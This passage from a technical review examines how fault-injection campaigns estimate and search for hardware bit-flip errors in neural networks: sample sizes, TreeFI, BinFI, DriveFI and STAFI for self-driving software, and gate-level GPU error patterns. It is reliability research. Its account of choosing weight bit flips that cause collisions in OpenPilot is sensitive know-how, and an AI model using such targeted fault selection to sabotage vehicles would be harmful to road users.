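(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 4,000 runs without a failure, the probability of failure could still be as high as 0.075 per cent, or about 1 in 1,300. After 500, it could be as high as 0.6 per cent. Jiao and colleagues ran a million experiments per group and reported vulnerability factors below 0.0001 per cent for most of Meta's embedding tables. One failure in a million is 0.0001 per cent, so a lower figure means that no failure occurred, and the true factor could still be as high as 0.0003 per cent.

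For rare failures, it makes more sense to set the margin relative to the rate. If researchers want to know p to within a fraction r of its value, then e = rp, and for a large fault space the formula becomes

n ≈ z²(1 − p) / (r² p)

A relative margin of 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, takes the following numbers of runs:

| True probability of harm | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 3,500 |
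| 1 in 100 | about 38,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 380,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 3.8 million |

In every row, the campaign would produce roughly 350 to 380 failures. The relative precision depends almost entirely on this number, and most of the runs are needed only because harmless faults are so common. In a hardware simulation that takes 25 minutes per inference, doing 3.8 million runs one after another would take about 180 years. Even then, the campaign would measure how common harmful faults are but would not list them all, which requires a search rather than sampling.

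### Reusing the same inputs

The formula assumes independent runs, but researchers often inject thousands of faults while the network processes the same input. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, for example, compared tasks using single questions and passages. Its 4,000 runs per model may give a good estimate for those inputs, but they provide very little evidence of how much the result would change with others.

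A program's vulnerability to faults varies with its input. *Modeling Input-Dependent Error Propagation in Programs* (2018) studies this variation in SDC probability and introduces vTRIDENT, a model that predicts it without further injections. Combining fault injection on one input with the model's predictions gives bounds on the SDC probability across many inputs.

The cost of reusing inputs can be calculated. Suppose the probability of harm varies between inputs with standard deviation τ around an average of p. If researchers choose m inputs at random and run k random faults on each, the variance of their estimate (the square of its standard deviation) is

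τ² / m + (p(1 − p) − τ²) / (mk)

Running more faults per input reduces only the second term. Suppose p is 10 per cent, τ is five percentage points, and researchers run 400 faults on each of 10 inputs. The usual formula gives a margin of ±0.9 points for 4,000 runs at 95 per cent confidence. The true margin is about ±3.2 points, the same as about 330 independent runs would give. With 4,000 faults on one input, the margin would be almost ±10 points, and the researchers could not tell this from their results.

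The best remedy is to draw a new input at random for each fault, as far as the software allows. Then m equals the number of runs, k is 1, and τ drops out of the formula.

Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues instead run all 10,000 test images for every fault they inject. This removes the variation that comes from choosing an input, because each fault has a fixed result on a fixed set of images. They say it also makes the faults independent, but that independence comes from drawing the faults at random. A campaign of 1,000 faults and 10,000 images performs ten million inferences, yet its sample size for estimating the share of harmful faults is still 1,000. The result also applies only to images like those in the test set.

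### Data-aware sampling

Setting p to 0.5 requires more injections than necessary when researchers have good reason to expect a much lower value. At 99 per cent confidence and a one-point margin of error, a large fault space needs about 16,600 injections if p is 0.5 but about 660 if p is 0.01. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues therefore estimate p for each bit position before the campaign, using only the network's weights.

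They assume that a flip is more likely to do harm the more it changes the number. For each bit position, they calculate the average change over all the weights:

D = D(0→1) × f₀ + D(1→0) × f₁

D(0→1) is the average change when the bit goes from 0 to 1, and f₀ is the share of weights in which the bit is 0. The other two terms cover flips from 1 to 0. They then rescale the result to a value between 0 and 0.5:

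p = 0.5 × (D − D_min) / (D_max − D_min)

D_min and D_max are the smallest and largest averages among the bit positions, excluding extreme outliers, which would make every other bit look harmless. The outliers get p = 0.5.

With these values of p, a campaign covering every layer and bit of ResNet-20 needs 207,837 injections instead of 4,885,760, or 1.21 per cent of all possible faults. In one of the larger layers, the count falls from 434,464 to 16,563. If the top exponent bit has p = 0.5, 13,577 of those injections go to that bit, leaving fewer than 3,000 for the other 31 bits.

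The researchers checked the results against exhaustive campaigns, which took 37 days for ResNet-20 and 54 days for MobileNetV2. The average error margin per layer was 0.08 per cent for ResNet-20 and 0.008 per cent for MobileNetV2, both well within the target. These averages are small partly because most faults in the weights are harmless.

The method's weakness is that a wrong guess for p can make the sample too small. If the calculation gives p = 0.01 for a bit whose true rate is 10 per cent, researchers will make about 660 injections and the real margin will be ±3 percentage points instead of ±1. They can discover this afterwards by recalculating the margin from the measured rate, provided they have injected enough faults to see the failures. But taken literally, the rescaling gives p = 0 for the bit with the smallest average change, and the formula then prescribes no injections for that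 bit.

### Iterative sampling

Researchers can also avoid an unnecessarily high p by measuring it during the campaign. They inject a small sample of faults, estimate p, calculate how many more faults they need, and repeat until the margin of error is small enough.

Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues show how this works for ResNet-20 as a whole, with a target margin of one percentage point at 99 per cent confidence. They begin with p = 0.5 and a loose margin of five points, which requires 670 injections. In their example, 1.32 per cent of these faults are harmful, and the margin calculated from that rate is 1.14 points, slightly too wide. With p = 0.0132, the formula gives a total of 876 injections, so they add 206. In the combined sample, 1.28 per cent of faults are harmful, with a margin of 0.98 points, so they stop. Exhaustive injection gives 1.16 per cent. Fixing the sample size in advance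 with p = 0.5 would have required 16,625 injections.

The final interval runs from 0.30 to 2.26 per cent, so the true rate is still uncertain by a factor of more than seven. The uncertainty is this large because the accepted margin of one percentage point is about as large as the rate itself. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 points takes about 70,000 injections on average, and narrowing it to 0.01 points takes about 5.3 million, almost a third of all the faults.

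An earlier iterative method halves the target margin after each round. The newer one chooses the next target from the measured rate P:

next margin = goal + 4P(1 − P) × (current margin / 3 − goal)

If a third of the current margin is already below the goal, the next round's target is the goal itself. When P is near 0 or 1, the formula also sets a target close to the goal, because reaching it takes relatively few injections. When P is near 0.5, the target is a third of the current margin. For a goal of 0.01 points on ResNet-20, this reduces the number of rounds from seven to three but saves only about 2 per cent of the injections.

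The savings are larger when researchers want a separate figure for each layer. On ResNet-20, the iterative method needs 15,416 injections for a margin of error of one percentage point in every layer, compared with 307,650 when p is fixed at 0.5. For MobileNetV2, the study reports a saving of 99.7 per cent, but it compares the iterative campaign with the 14,894,400 injections needed for every layer and bit. The saving is 95 per cent when compared with the 838,988 injections that the 2023 paper gives for layers alone.

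The stopping rule can end a campaign too early because it calculates the margin from the measured rate. If the first round contains no failures, the margin is zero and the campaign stops. Suppose the target margin is 0.1 percentage points and the true failure rate is 0.15 per cent. A first round sized for a margin of three points has about 1,850 injections and a 6 per cent chance of producing no failures. The campaign would then report a rate and margin of zero, although the error is 0.15 points. At 99 per cent confidence, an error above the target should occur no more than 1 per cent of the time. An interval that remains valid for small counts, such as the 3/n limit when there are no failures, would keep the campaign going.

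An estimate of zero wrong predictions is often correct. The exhaustive campaign on ResNet-20 found no wrong predictions from faults in bits 0 to 19, and on MobileNetV2 the same was true of bits 0 to 22. Faults in bit 30, the top exponent bit, caused most of the wrong predictions.

### TreeFI

Data-aware sampling distinguishes between bits but not between the values in a layer, even though the harm from a flip depends on both. Bires and colleagues showed that in a layer of ResNet8, flipping the same bit hardly affected accuracy for some ranges of activation values and sharply reduced it for others. TreeFI therefore divides the values into ranges and samples each range separately, a technique called stratified sampling.

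For activations, it works as follows:

1. The program runs the network without faults on a set of images and counts how often each value occurs in each layer. It groups values that differ by less than 0.0001, which cuts the preparation from more than a day in large cases to a few seconds.
2. For each layer and bit, it divides the values into intervals in which a flip changes the number by a similar amount. It finds the boundaries with a regression tree, a standard method that repeatedly splits data where the quantity of interest changes most. In practice, each tree produces at most about 15 intervals.
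3. It gives each interval a risk score between 0 and 1, based only on the size of the numerical change.
4. It decides how many faults to inject in each interval, finds activations whose fault-free values lie there, and flips the chosen bit in one of them at random.
5. It measures how often the flips in each interval change the predicted class, then combines the results according to how common each interval is.

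The risk score for interval k is

r_k = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(d_k − β))), with β = log₁₀(γ × a_max)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, not the error margin. The term d_k is the average logarithm of the change that the flip causes, and a_max is the largest fault-free value in the layer. A change much larger than γ times a_max gets a score near 1, and a much smaller change gets a score near 0. The sharpness s controls how abruptly the score rises in between. The main experiments on activations use s = 2 and values of γ from 1 to 10.

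If W_k is the share of the layer's values that fall in interval k, the number of injections there is proportional to

W_k × √(r_k(1 − r_k))

An interval therefore gets more injections if it is common and if the outcome is hard to predict. A score near 0 or near 1 leads to few injections, because the method expects nearly all of the flips to have the same outcome. Finally, the estimate for the layer and bit is

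p̂ = sum over intervals of W_k × (measured share of harmful flips in interval k)

Stratified sampling can need far fewer injections than ordinary random sampling. Suppose 80 per cent of the values in a layer lie in an interval where a flip does harm 0.1 per cent of the time, and the rest lie where it does harm 90 per cent of the time. The overall rate is about 18 per cent. An ordinary random sample needs about 9,800 injections for a one-point margin at 99 per cent confidence, even if the researchers know this rate in advance. If the risk scores equal the true rates, stratified sampling needs only about 480, with 143 in the low-risk interval and 340 in the high-risk one.

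If none of the 143 flips is harmful and 306 of the 340 are, the estimate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 18 per cent. The weights correct for the fact that the campaign deliberately oversampled the dangerous interval. Without them, the estimate would be 306 out of 483, or 63 per cent.

Bires and colleagues tested the method against an exhaustive campaign on ResNet8's activations, using 5,000 images. They set a target margin of error of one percentage point at 99 per cent confidence for the statistical campaigns, which they ran on an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

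| Method | Injections | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative sampling | 979,021 | 9 h 35 min |
| Data-aware sampling | 740,354 | 7 h 13 min |
| TreeFI, γ = 10 | 34,934 | 28 min |

The exhaustive campaign needed about 270 times as many injections as TreeFI. TreeFI identified the same bits and layers as most vulnerable, and its average errors were within the one-point target. Its errors were smaller than the other two methods' in the most vulnerable layers and in bit 30. Iterative sampling did worse than data-aware sampling here, and Bires and colleagues note that many of its early injections can go to bits that turn out to be harmless.

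They attribute TreeFI's accuracy mainly to the weights. When they applied the same weights to the data-aware results for another network, the estimates matched those from TreeFI. It is a little surprising that the weights matter so much, because an ordinary random sample should already contain each range of values in roughly its natural proportion, so the weights should correct only chance imbalances. Those imbalances may be large where a bit receives few injections.

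The savings were greater still for DeiT, a family of image classifiers built from transformers:

| Network | Data-aware sampling | TreeFI, γ = 1 | TreeFI, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 740,354 | 100,046 | 34,934 |
| RepVGG-A0 | 1,812,919 | 308,303 | 103,552 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 1,664,695 | 137,091 | 34,816 |
| DeiT-Small | 1,749,489 | 113,820 | 24,254 |
| DeiT-Base | 1,781,928 | 121,702 | 26,970 |

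The largest reduction was a factor of 72.1, for DeiT-Small. TreeFI took 6 hours 42 minutes to analyze all of DeiT-Tiny, while data-aware sampling took 111 hours 30 minutes for the first three layers alone. For faults in weights, the reduction was smaller, a factor of 6.4 to 17.9, because weights vary less than activations.

### How far to trust the one-point target

TreeFI's sample sizes depend on its risk scores, which are guesses about harm based on the size of the numerical change. In the invented example, suppose flips in the common interval cause harm 5 per cent of the time instead of 0.1 per cent. With the same 483 injections, the margin is then ±3.8 points instead of the promised ±1. The estimate is still right on average, and the researchers would probably notice that about seven of the 143 flips in that interval caused harm.

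Very high scores carry a similar risk. A change from 0.5 to 10³⁸ gets a score of practically 1, so the method treats harm as certain and calls for very few injections. But Ahmadilivani and colleagues found with *DeepVigor+* that networks mask some enormous errors.

The table above also gives reason to doubt that the sample size guarantees the margin. Both TreeFI columns have the same target margin and confidence, but changing γ from 1 to 10 cuts the number of injections by a factor of three to five. The setting γ is unrelated to the true failure rates, so it could not change the sample size this much if that size guaranteed the margin. In the first layer of DeiT-Tiny, TreeFI with γ = 10 used only 1,042 injections for 32 bit positions, an average of 33 each. If none of 33 flips does harm, the data alone can rule out only failure rates above about 13 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. The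 claim to be within one percentage point therefore depends mostly on the risk scores.

Bires and colleagues tested 88 combinations of the sharpness s and γ on ResNet8. In 60 of them, the estimates stayed within one point of the exhaustive result for every layer and bit. The 28 that failed all had a sharpness above 3. Values up to 3 worked even with γ at 50,000, so the sharpness of 2 used in the main experiments looks safe for this network.

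High sharpness fails because it makes the method overconfident. If the typical change in an interval is ten times the threshold γ × a_max, the interval's risk score r is 0.88 at s = 2, and √(r(1 − r)) is 0.32. At s = 16, the score is 0.9999999 and the square root is about 0.0003, so the interval gets almost no injections.

The researchers could identify the safe range only because they had the exhaustive result. An exhaustive campaign was infeasible for the DeiT networks, where the savings are largest, so they could compare TreeFI only with data-aware sampling on a few layers. TreeFI followed the same broad pattern, which is encouraging but does not establish a one-point margin for every bit. A cautious user could treat TreeFI's first sample as a pilot, recalculate the margin from the measured rates, and add injections wherever an interval has too few.

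### Errors that more runs cannot reduce

All these methods reduce the number of runs needed to control sampling error, the difference between the sample and the full set of faults the researchers chose to consider. If that set does not resemble the faults in real hardware, the estimate has a second error that a larger sample cannot remove.

The second error, which arises when software injection does not reproduce the hardware's behaviour, can be large. Tonetto and colleagues compared software injection with detailed simulation of a systolic array, and found that the network's label changed in 2.98 per cent of the software trials and 0.55 per cent of the simulated ones. With 16,560 software injections, the sampling margin around 2.98 per cent would be about ±0.34 points at 99 per cent confidence. A hundred times as many injections would reduce the margin to ±0.03 points, but the gap of 2.43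 points between the two methods would remain.

Bires and colleagues use single-bit flips because these define a complete set of faults against which to check a sampling method. They say they are not trying to judge whether this fault model is realistic, and they acknowledge that real faults may corrupt several bits at once. In gate-level GPU simulations by Tung and colleagues, single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors.

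## How are rare but dangerous faults found?

A fault injection campaign can accurately estimate how often faults do harm without finding the few that do the most harm. Bires and colleagues treat estimating the rate and finding the most harmful faults as separate aims. Engineers need the average rate to judge whether a system is reliable enough, and a list of dangerous faults to decide what to protect.

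Uniform random injection is suited to estimating the overall effect of faults but not to finding rare dangerous ones, because it finds them only in proportion to the share of the fault space it covers. *Aspis* (Schmedding, Yang and colleagues, 2024) counts about 2.4 billion possible single-bit faults in the convolutional weights of Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving software. About 16,600 random injections are enough for an overall estimate, but they would cover only 0.0007 per cent of those faults. If 1,000 of the faults could cause a crash, these injections would have a 0.7 per cent chance of hitting even one of them. The chance of finding a dangerous fault is lower still if it is dangerous only at certain moments of a drive.

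### Binary search over bit positions

*BinFI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) finds critical bits, which are bits whose flip makes the output wrong. The method relies on the assumption that a larger numerical error does at least as much harm as a smaller one in the same direction. Most operations in a neural network have this property, called monotonicity. Multiplying errors by a weight preserves their order of size, and so do the rectifier and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values. If a flip does no harm, the program can therefore treat flips that cause smaller errors in the same direction as harmless too.

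BinFI corrupts the output values of the network's operations. It searches a value's 0 bits and 1 bits separately, because flipping a 0 raises a positive number and flipping a 1 lowers it. Suppose the value is 5 and the network's answer changes only if a fault adds more than 100. In the 32-bit fixed-point format that Chen and colleagues used, 29 of the bits after the sign bit are 0, and flipping them adds anything from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2²⁰. The search goes as follows:

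1. It flips the middle bit on the list, which adds 64. The answer stays the same, so the search moves to higher bits.
2. It tries 16,384, then 1,024, then 256. The answer changes each time, so the search moves back towards lower bits.
3. It tries 128, and the answer changes again. The boundary therefore lies between 64 and 128.

Five injections have classified all 29 bits. A second, shorter search covers the 1 bits.

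Across eight models, from a simple nearest-neighbour classifier to networks that steer cars, BinFI used about 20 per cent as many runs as exhaustive injection. It found 99.56 per cent of the critical bits on average, and 99.63 per cent of the bits it flagged were critical. Random injection with the same number of runs found about 19 per cent of the critical bits. BinFI's saving grows with the number of bits in each value, since doubling the bits adds only about one step to each search.

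Critical bits were fairly common in these tests. In one steering network, 53 per cent of the possible flips changed the steering angle by more than 5 degrees, and 41 per cent changed it by more than 60. The number format probably explains much of this, because its 21 integer bits allow errors of up to about a million. With so many critical bits, even a small miss rate leaves many undetected. At the 5-degree threshold, BinFI missed 0.44 per cent of 2.27 million critical bits, or about 10,000.

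The assumption of monotonicity can fail when an error reaches the output by several paths. Chen and colleagues give the example of an error of size x whose effect on the output is

2 × max(x − 1, 0) − max(x, 0)

An error of 2 has no effect because the two terms cancel, but an error of 0.5 changes the output by −0.5. If BinFI tried the larger error first, it would wrongly classify the smaller one as harmless. The assumption that errors smaller than a harmless one are also harmless fails again for local response normalisation, an older technique that rescales each value according to its neighbours. In a version of the image classifier AlexNet that uses this technique, BinFI still found 98.8 per cent of the critical bits, but nearly a quarter of the bits it flagged were harmless.

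### Ranking the parameters

A search can also start with the weights most likely to matter. *PrioriFI* (Weng, Meza and colleagues, 2025) does this for small networks on devices with little memory and power. One of its test cases, ECON-T, compresses data inside a particle detector at CERN, where radiation is intense.

PrioriFI first ranks the weights using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the network's loss (its measure of error). These derivatives show how sharply the loss curves as a weight changes. The initial order puts the top bit of every weight first, then the second bit of every weight, and so on. The program then uses the results of earlier injections to choose which bit to flip next.

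These updates are useful because higher bits are not always more sensitive. Weng and colleagues score each network from −1 to +1, where +1 means sensitivity always follows bit order and 0 means exceptions are as common as agreement. Their three networks scored only 0.25 to 0.40. They attribute the exceptions to later operations, such as the rectifier, that mask some large errors. This may not contradict BinFI's high accuracy, because BinFI needs only the boundary between harmful and harmless bits, not the correct order within each group. BinFI also corrupts computed values rather than weights.

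In floating-point weights, flipping a higher bit can do less damage than flipping a lower one. The FP32 weight 0.01, for example, has a 1 in bit 29 and a 0 in bit 25. Flipping bit 29 shrinks the weight almost to zero, while flipping bit 25 raises it to 0.16. A search that starts with the highest bits would try the less damaging of these two flips first.

Weng and colleagues compared how quickly each method found half of the sensitive bits:

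| Network | Hessian ranking alone | PrioriFI |
|---|---|---|
| ECON-T | 22.7 times faster than random | 37.5 times |
| SmartPixel | 4.2 times | 6.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 7.0 times | 6.7 times |

A random search without repeats has to test about half of the bits to find half of the sensitive ones. A speedup of 37.5 therefore means testing a little over 1 per cent of the bits, and a speedup of 6 about 8 per cent. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, learning from earlier injections worked no better than the fixed ranking.

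Other rankings use techniques designed to explain a network's decisions. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) reports that flipping bits in the weights with the highest explanation scores reduced accuracy more than flipping bits in the largest weights or in random ones. Deliberately chosen flips can do far more harm than random failure rates suggest. *Hessian-Aware Training for Enhancing DNN Resilience to Bitwise Corruptions in Their Parameters* reports that a single wrong parameter bit can reduce accuracy by up to 99 per cent.

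### Finding dangerous moments in a drive

In a self-driving car, the same fault can be harmless on an empty road and dangerous behind a braking lorry. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, built DriveFI to search for dangerous combinations of fault and scene, where a scene is one camera frame. They measure safety by the margin

δ = d_safe − d_stop

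Here d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it.

Suppose a car is travelling at 33.5 metres per second (about 120 kilometres per hour) and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs about 93.5 metres to stop. If a wrong throttle command adds 1 metre per second to its speed, it needs about 99.2 metres. The extra 5.7 metres don't matter if the margin was 20 metres, but they do if another car has just cut in and reduced the margin to 2 metres.

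DriveFI predicts the effect of a fault with a Bayesian network, a model that represents each variable by a probability distribution that depends on the variables influencing it. The variables include the positions of other vehicles, the planned commands, the throttle, and the car's speed. Jha and colleagues trained the model on simulated drives, some with random faults. The search then has three stages:

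1. The simulator runs each drive without faults and records the variables in every scene.
2. For each scene and each possible fault, the model fixes one variable at its faulty value, predicts the car's state one time step later, and calculates the new stopping distance.
3. The simulator runs only the faults that the model predicts will make δ zero or negative.

The researchers used 41 types of fault in Apollo, each corrupting the output of one software module for a single scene. Examples include setting the throttle to its maximum and making an obstacle disappear. A drive with 2,400 scenes has 98,400 possible faults. At nine minutes per simulation, testing them all would take 615 days.

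DriveFI selected 561 faults over three drives in less than four hours. Simulating them took about 54 more hours, and 460 of them (82 per cent) caused a hazard, meaning that the car came within a metre of an obstacle or left its lane. These hazards occurred in only 68 of the 7,200 scenes. Typical dangerous moments were when the software first registered a pedestrian and when the car began to brake.

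The reported speedup of 3,690 times compares the four hours of selection with 615 days of simulation for a single drive. Counting all three drives and adding the 54 hours of simulation to the selection time gives a speedup of about 760 times.

Jha and colleagues also ran about 5,000 random injections over several weeks and found no hazards. But many of these injected a different kind of fault, including 2,400 runs that flipped bits in GPU instructions, all on NVIDIA's DriveAV software rather than Apollo. If the researchers had drawn 5,000 faults at random from DriveFI's own 295,200 candidates, they could have expected to find about eight of the 460 known hazards and miss the rest.

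DriveFI shows which wrong values are dangerous and when, but not how often a hardware fault produces them. A bit flip in a GPU may never set the throttle to exactly its maximum. Its model also predicts only one step ahead, so DriveFI could miss faults whose effects build up slowly.

### Why a wrong output need not cause an accident

In the 2,400 GPU runs, 1.9 per cent of the faults corrupted the commands sent to the steering, throttle or brakes without any alarm, yet the car stayed safe every time. A study that checked only the software's output would have counted these faults as failures.

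One reason is that the software receives new sensor data 7.5 times a second in these experiments. A transient fault may spoil one frame, but the software may still recognise the pedestrian in the next. It also tracks objects over time, so it does not lose an object just because it fails to detect it in one frame. In some runs the software misclassified an object for up to eight frames in a row and still recovered.

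Data from one sensor can also correct errors in data from another. DriveFI never selected faults in the camera's own classification of an object, presumably because the driving software combines it with data from the lidar, a laser scanner. But 15 per cent of the critical faults changed the object's class after the data had been combined, when no second sensor could correct it.

The last safeguard is the controller, which smooths sudden changes in the commands and responds to the car's actual motion. In one DriveAV run, the researchers corrupted the throttle for 30 consecutive scenes. The car sped up, and the software then braked until it had undone the effect. In an Apollo run, a throttle fault of the same length left too little time to stop, and the car entered an unsafe state.

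### When the wrong value persists

New frames help less when the fault is in a stored weight, because the network uses the same wrong weight for every frame. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such faults in OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system. They flipped two bits at a time, which ECC can normally detect but not correct, so the experiment represents a system that keeps running after an error is detected.

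The STAFI method scores each weight by (g × w)², where w is the weight and g is the gradient of the error in the car's predicted path. It keeps the 100 highest-scoring weights and tests single-bit flips in them on recorded driving data. It chooses the flip that most shifts the predicted path in a dangerous direction, such as to the left, then searches for a second flip to add. In the simulator, it activates the faults at a risky moment, such as when the car is too close to the vehicle ahead and gaining on it.

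Zhao and colleagues ran 400 one-minute simulations for STAFI, covering four traffic situations. The table gives the share of runs with each outcome:

| Choice of bits | Time of fault | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random weights | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random choice from top 20 weights | Random | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
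| STAFI's bit search | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| STAFI's bit search | Risky moment | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Most of the increase comes from choosing which bits to corrupt. Choosing when to corrupt them adds much less, as expected when a wrong weight persists until the car reaches a dangerous situation.

The study's main result is that STAFI found 29.56 times as many hazards as the best alternative. This figure is the ratio of the summed hazard percentages, 42.25 + 76 for STAFI and 3 + 1 for the alternative. One of the alternative's four percentage points comes from lane departures that also occurred without a fault. The comparison is also weakened because the alternatives flipped only sign bits, while STAFI could choose exponent bits as well. Zhao and colleagues conclude that ranking weights by gradient fails to identify dangerous faults, but some of the difference in hazards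 may come from the restriction to sign bits.

### The price of a guided search

A guided search produces a biased sample, so the 82 per cent hazard rate among DriveFI's selected faults measures how well its model selects hazardous faults, not how dangerous a typical fault is. The 460 known hazards are 0.16 per cent of all the candidates, but the true share could be higher because nobody simulated the candidates that weren't selected.

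Reweighting the results, as in stratified sampling, can correct the bias only if every fault had a known, nonzero chance of being tested. DriveFI and STAFI leave out the faults they rank as unimportant, so reweighting their results cannot account for those faults.

BinFI is a partial exception because it infers an outcome for every bit it covers. Its overall failure rates were within about 0.2 percentage points of the exhaustive results. Chen and colleagues still recommend random injection when only the average matters, because it gives nearly the same result with far fewer runs.

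A guided search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. Zhao and colleagues saw no forward collisions when they flipped sign bits in weights chosen at random from the 50 top-ranked ones. If they had stopped there, OpenPilot would have looked robust. DriveFI found no critical faults in one of its three drives, but all the other vehicles in that drive were in a different lane.

One way to check for missed hazards is to test a random sample of the faults that the search rejected. If 3,000 random faults from DriveFI's rejected candidates all proved harmless, the researchers could say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 0.1 per cent of those candidates were hazardous. Nearly 300 hazards could still remain undiscovered, and the simulations would take about 19 days.

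## How closely do injected faults match real ones?

Most software injectors flip one random bit in one value that the program uses. This is close to what a particle does to an unprotected memory cell. But a chip also contains many gates and cells that software cannot access. A fault in one of these may vanish before it affects the program, or it may corrupt thousands of values. These injectors therefore model every fault as reaching the program as a single flipped bit.

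These assumptions can bias results in either direction. In the ENFOR-SA comparison, software injection overstated the share of harmful faults because it did not account for masking inside the hardware. Injecting a single bit flip can understate the effect of a fault that corrupts many values at once.

### From one flipped cell to several wrong bits

In *Rethinking Error Injection for Effective Resilience* (2014), Mirkhani, Cho and colleagues flipped single bits in flip-flops, the small storage cells inside a processor's logic, and recorded how the resulting errors appeared in the registers that programs use. They made 160,000 injections in IVM, a processor that executes instructions out of order, and 320,000 in LEON3, a simpler design.

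On IVM, only 15 per cent of the errors that reached the registers flipped a single bit, and more than 60 per cent flipped two to ten bits. On LEON3, about 45 per cent flipped a single bit. On IVM, 35 per cent of the errors reached the registers over several clock cycles, not all at once as is usually assumed.

Mirkhani and colleagues still treat a single flip in a flip-flop as the "gold standard" for modeling radiation faults, because earlier tests on an IBM processor found that its effects closely matched those of a particle beam. The bit flip is a good model where the particle strikes, but it becomes unreliable when an injector applies it further along, to a register or a layer's output.

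### Stuck wires in a data-centre GPU

Tung and colleagues, from NVIDIA, Duke University and the University of Rochester, studied permanent faults instead. The 25,000 or so cases of silent corruption in their gate-level campaign contained about 600 million wrong values:

| What the wrong value was | Share of wrong values |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Some other ordinary number | 48.31% |
| Plus or minus infinity | 0.62% |
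| Not a number (NaN) | 0.39% |

Engineers who train large models often watch for infinities and NaNs as a sign of trouble. These made up only 1.01 per cent of the wrong values, so Tung and colleagues conclude that such checks may catch only a small part of silent corruption. This doesn't quite follow, because the figure is a share of wrong values, not of faults. The average case had about 24,000 wrong values, and a single NaN among them is enough to raise an alarm. The checks could therefore catch well over 1 per cent of faults, or less than 1 per cent if a few faults produced most of the NaNs.

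Single-bit flips made up less than 40 per cent of the wrong values in the "other ordinary number" group, whichever part of the GPU contained the fault, and the rest had several bits changed at once. Tung and colleagues contrast this with a report on ordinary processors (CPUs), where single-bit flips made up 72 to 98 per cent.

Within each number, the lowest bits flipped most often and the exponent bits least often, which Tung and colleagues attribute to the simpler circuits that handle exponents. In injection studies, flipping the top exponent bit consistently does the most damage. An injector that picks bits uniformly chooses this bit in one of every 32 flips of an FP32 number, and the gate-level results suggest that a stuck wire changes it less often. Such an injector may therefore exaggerate the harm from each wrong value while greatly understating how many values are wrong.

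The pattern of errors depended on which circuit was faulty:

- **Control logic**, which schedules the GPU's work, often corrupted 20 to 75 per cent of a processing block's output, mostly by leaving zeroes.
- **Caches and data buffers** also corrupted many values, but mostly by flipping bits.
- **Arithmetic circuits** usually corrupted fewer values per fault. They take up most of the chip's area, however, so they contain most of the faults.

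Errors also recurred at regular intervals in the output. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps, so Tung and colleagues numbered the output positions repeatedly from 0 to 31. For some combinations of circuit and number format, the error rate repeated every 16 positions, and for others every 8, 4 or 2. With a period of 8, for example, a fault that often corrupts position 3 also tends to corrupt positions 11, 19 and 27. This is probably because threads in a warp share circuits. An injector that corrupts each value independently would not reproduce this pattern.

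### How far the GPU figures carry over

The simulated GPU had two processing blocks, so a fault that disabled one of them could ruin half of the output. NVIDIA's A100 has 108, so the same fault would ruin less than 1 per cent of the output of a calculation spread evenly over all of them.

Many of the zeroes are probably an artefact of the test. The simulator filled the output memory with zeroes before each program ran, so if a control fault stopped a calculation from storing its result, the zeroes stayed there. In a real program, that memory may still hold numbers from an earlier calculation, so the fault would leave plausible but outdated values.

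The campaign also used only stuck-at faults, although many real defects delay signals or connect neighbouring wires. Tung and colleagues argue that most of these defects would produce similar error patterns, because the errors travel through the same circuits to the output, though they accept that some physical defects could affect a wider area. Their argument is reasonable, but the campaign didn't test it. A slow circuit fails only under some conditions, so its errors may occur at a different rate even if their patterns are similar.

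Each test program performed only one kind of operation. Their outputs ranged from 1.8 kilobytes to 64 megabytes, so the programs with the largest outputs can dominate the totals. A network with a different mix of operations could have quite different percentages of zeroes and flipped bits.

These limits do little to justify the single-bit model, since Mirkhani and colleagues also found multi-bit errors on two other processors, with transient faults and different programs. The finding that one fault often changes several bits is much more certain than the exact percentages.

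### Injecting from measured patterns

Gate-level simulation is far too slow for a whole language model, but its statistics can guide a fast software injector. Tung and colleagues propose a template that works as follows:

1. The user chooses an operation, a number format and the faulty part of the GPU, and looks up the error statistics for that combination.
2. The program lays out the operation's output as one long list and divides it into chunks that match the repeating pattern of errors.
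3. Within each chunk, it chooses which values to corrupt, using the measured error rate for each position.
4. It draws a type of error for each chosen value: zero, infinity, NaN or flipped bits.
5. If the type is flipped bits, it draws the number of flips and their positions from the measured distributions.

This takes little more computation than flipping a random bit. Mirkhani and colleagues had suggested the same basic approach in 2014, which was to run a small sample of detailed hardware injections and use the results to build a better random error generator.

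Tung and colleagues describe the template but do not test it on a neural network. A user would also have to decide how to handle the zeroes, because copying their measured share would copy the artefact of the empty memory. Random draws also lack the repeatability of a permanent fault. A wire that is always stuck at 0 gives the same wrong answer each time the same circuit receives the same input. If each run used fresh random errors, a check that repeats the calculation and compares the answers would look effective, but it could miss the real fault if both calculations used the same faulty circuit.

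### A check against neutron beams

Particle beams cause real transient faults, which researchers can compare with injected ones. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) compared the two in YOLOv3, a network that finds objects in images. They exposed NVIDIA GPUs running the network to neutron beams in Britain and the United States, then injected faults into it with a modified version of NVBitFI.

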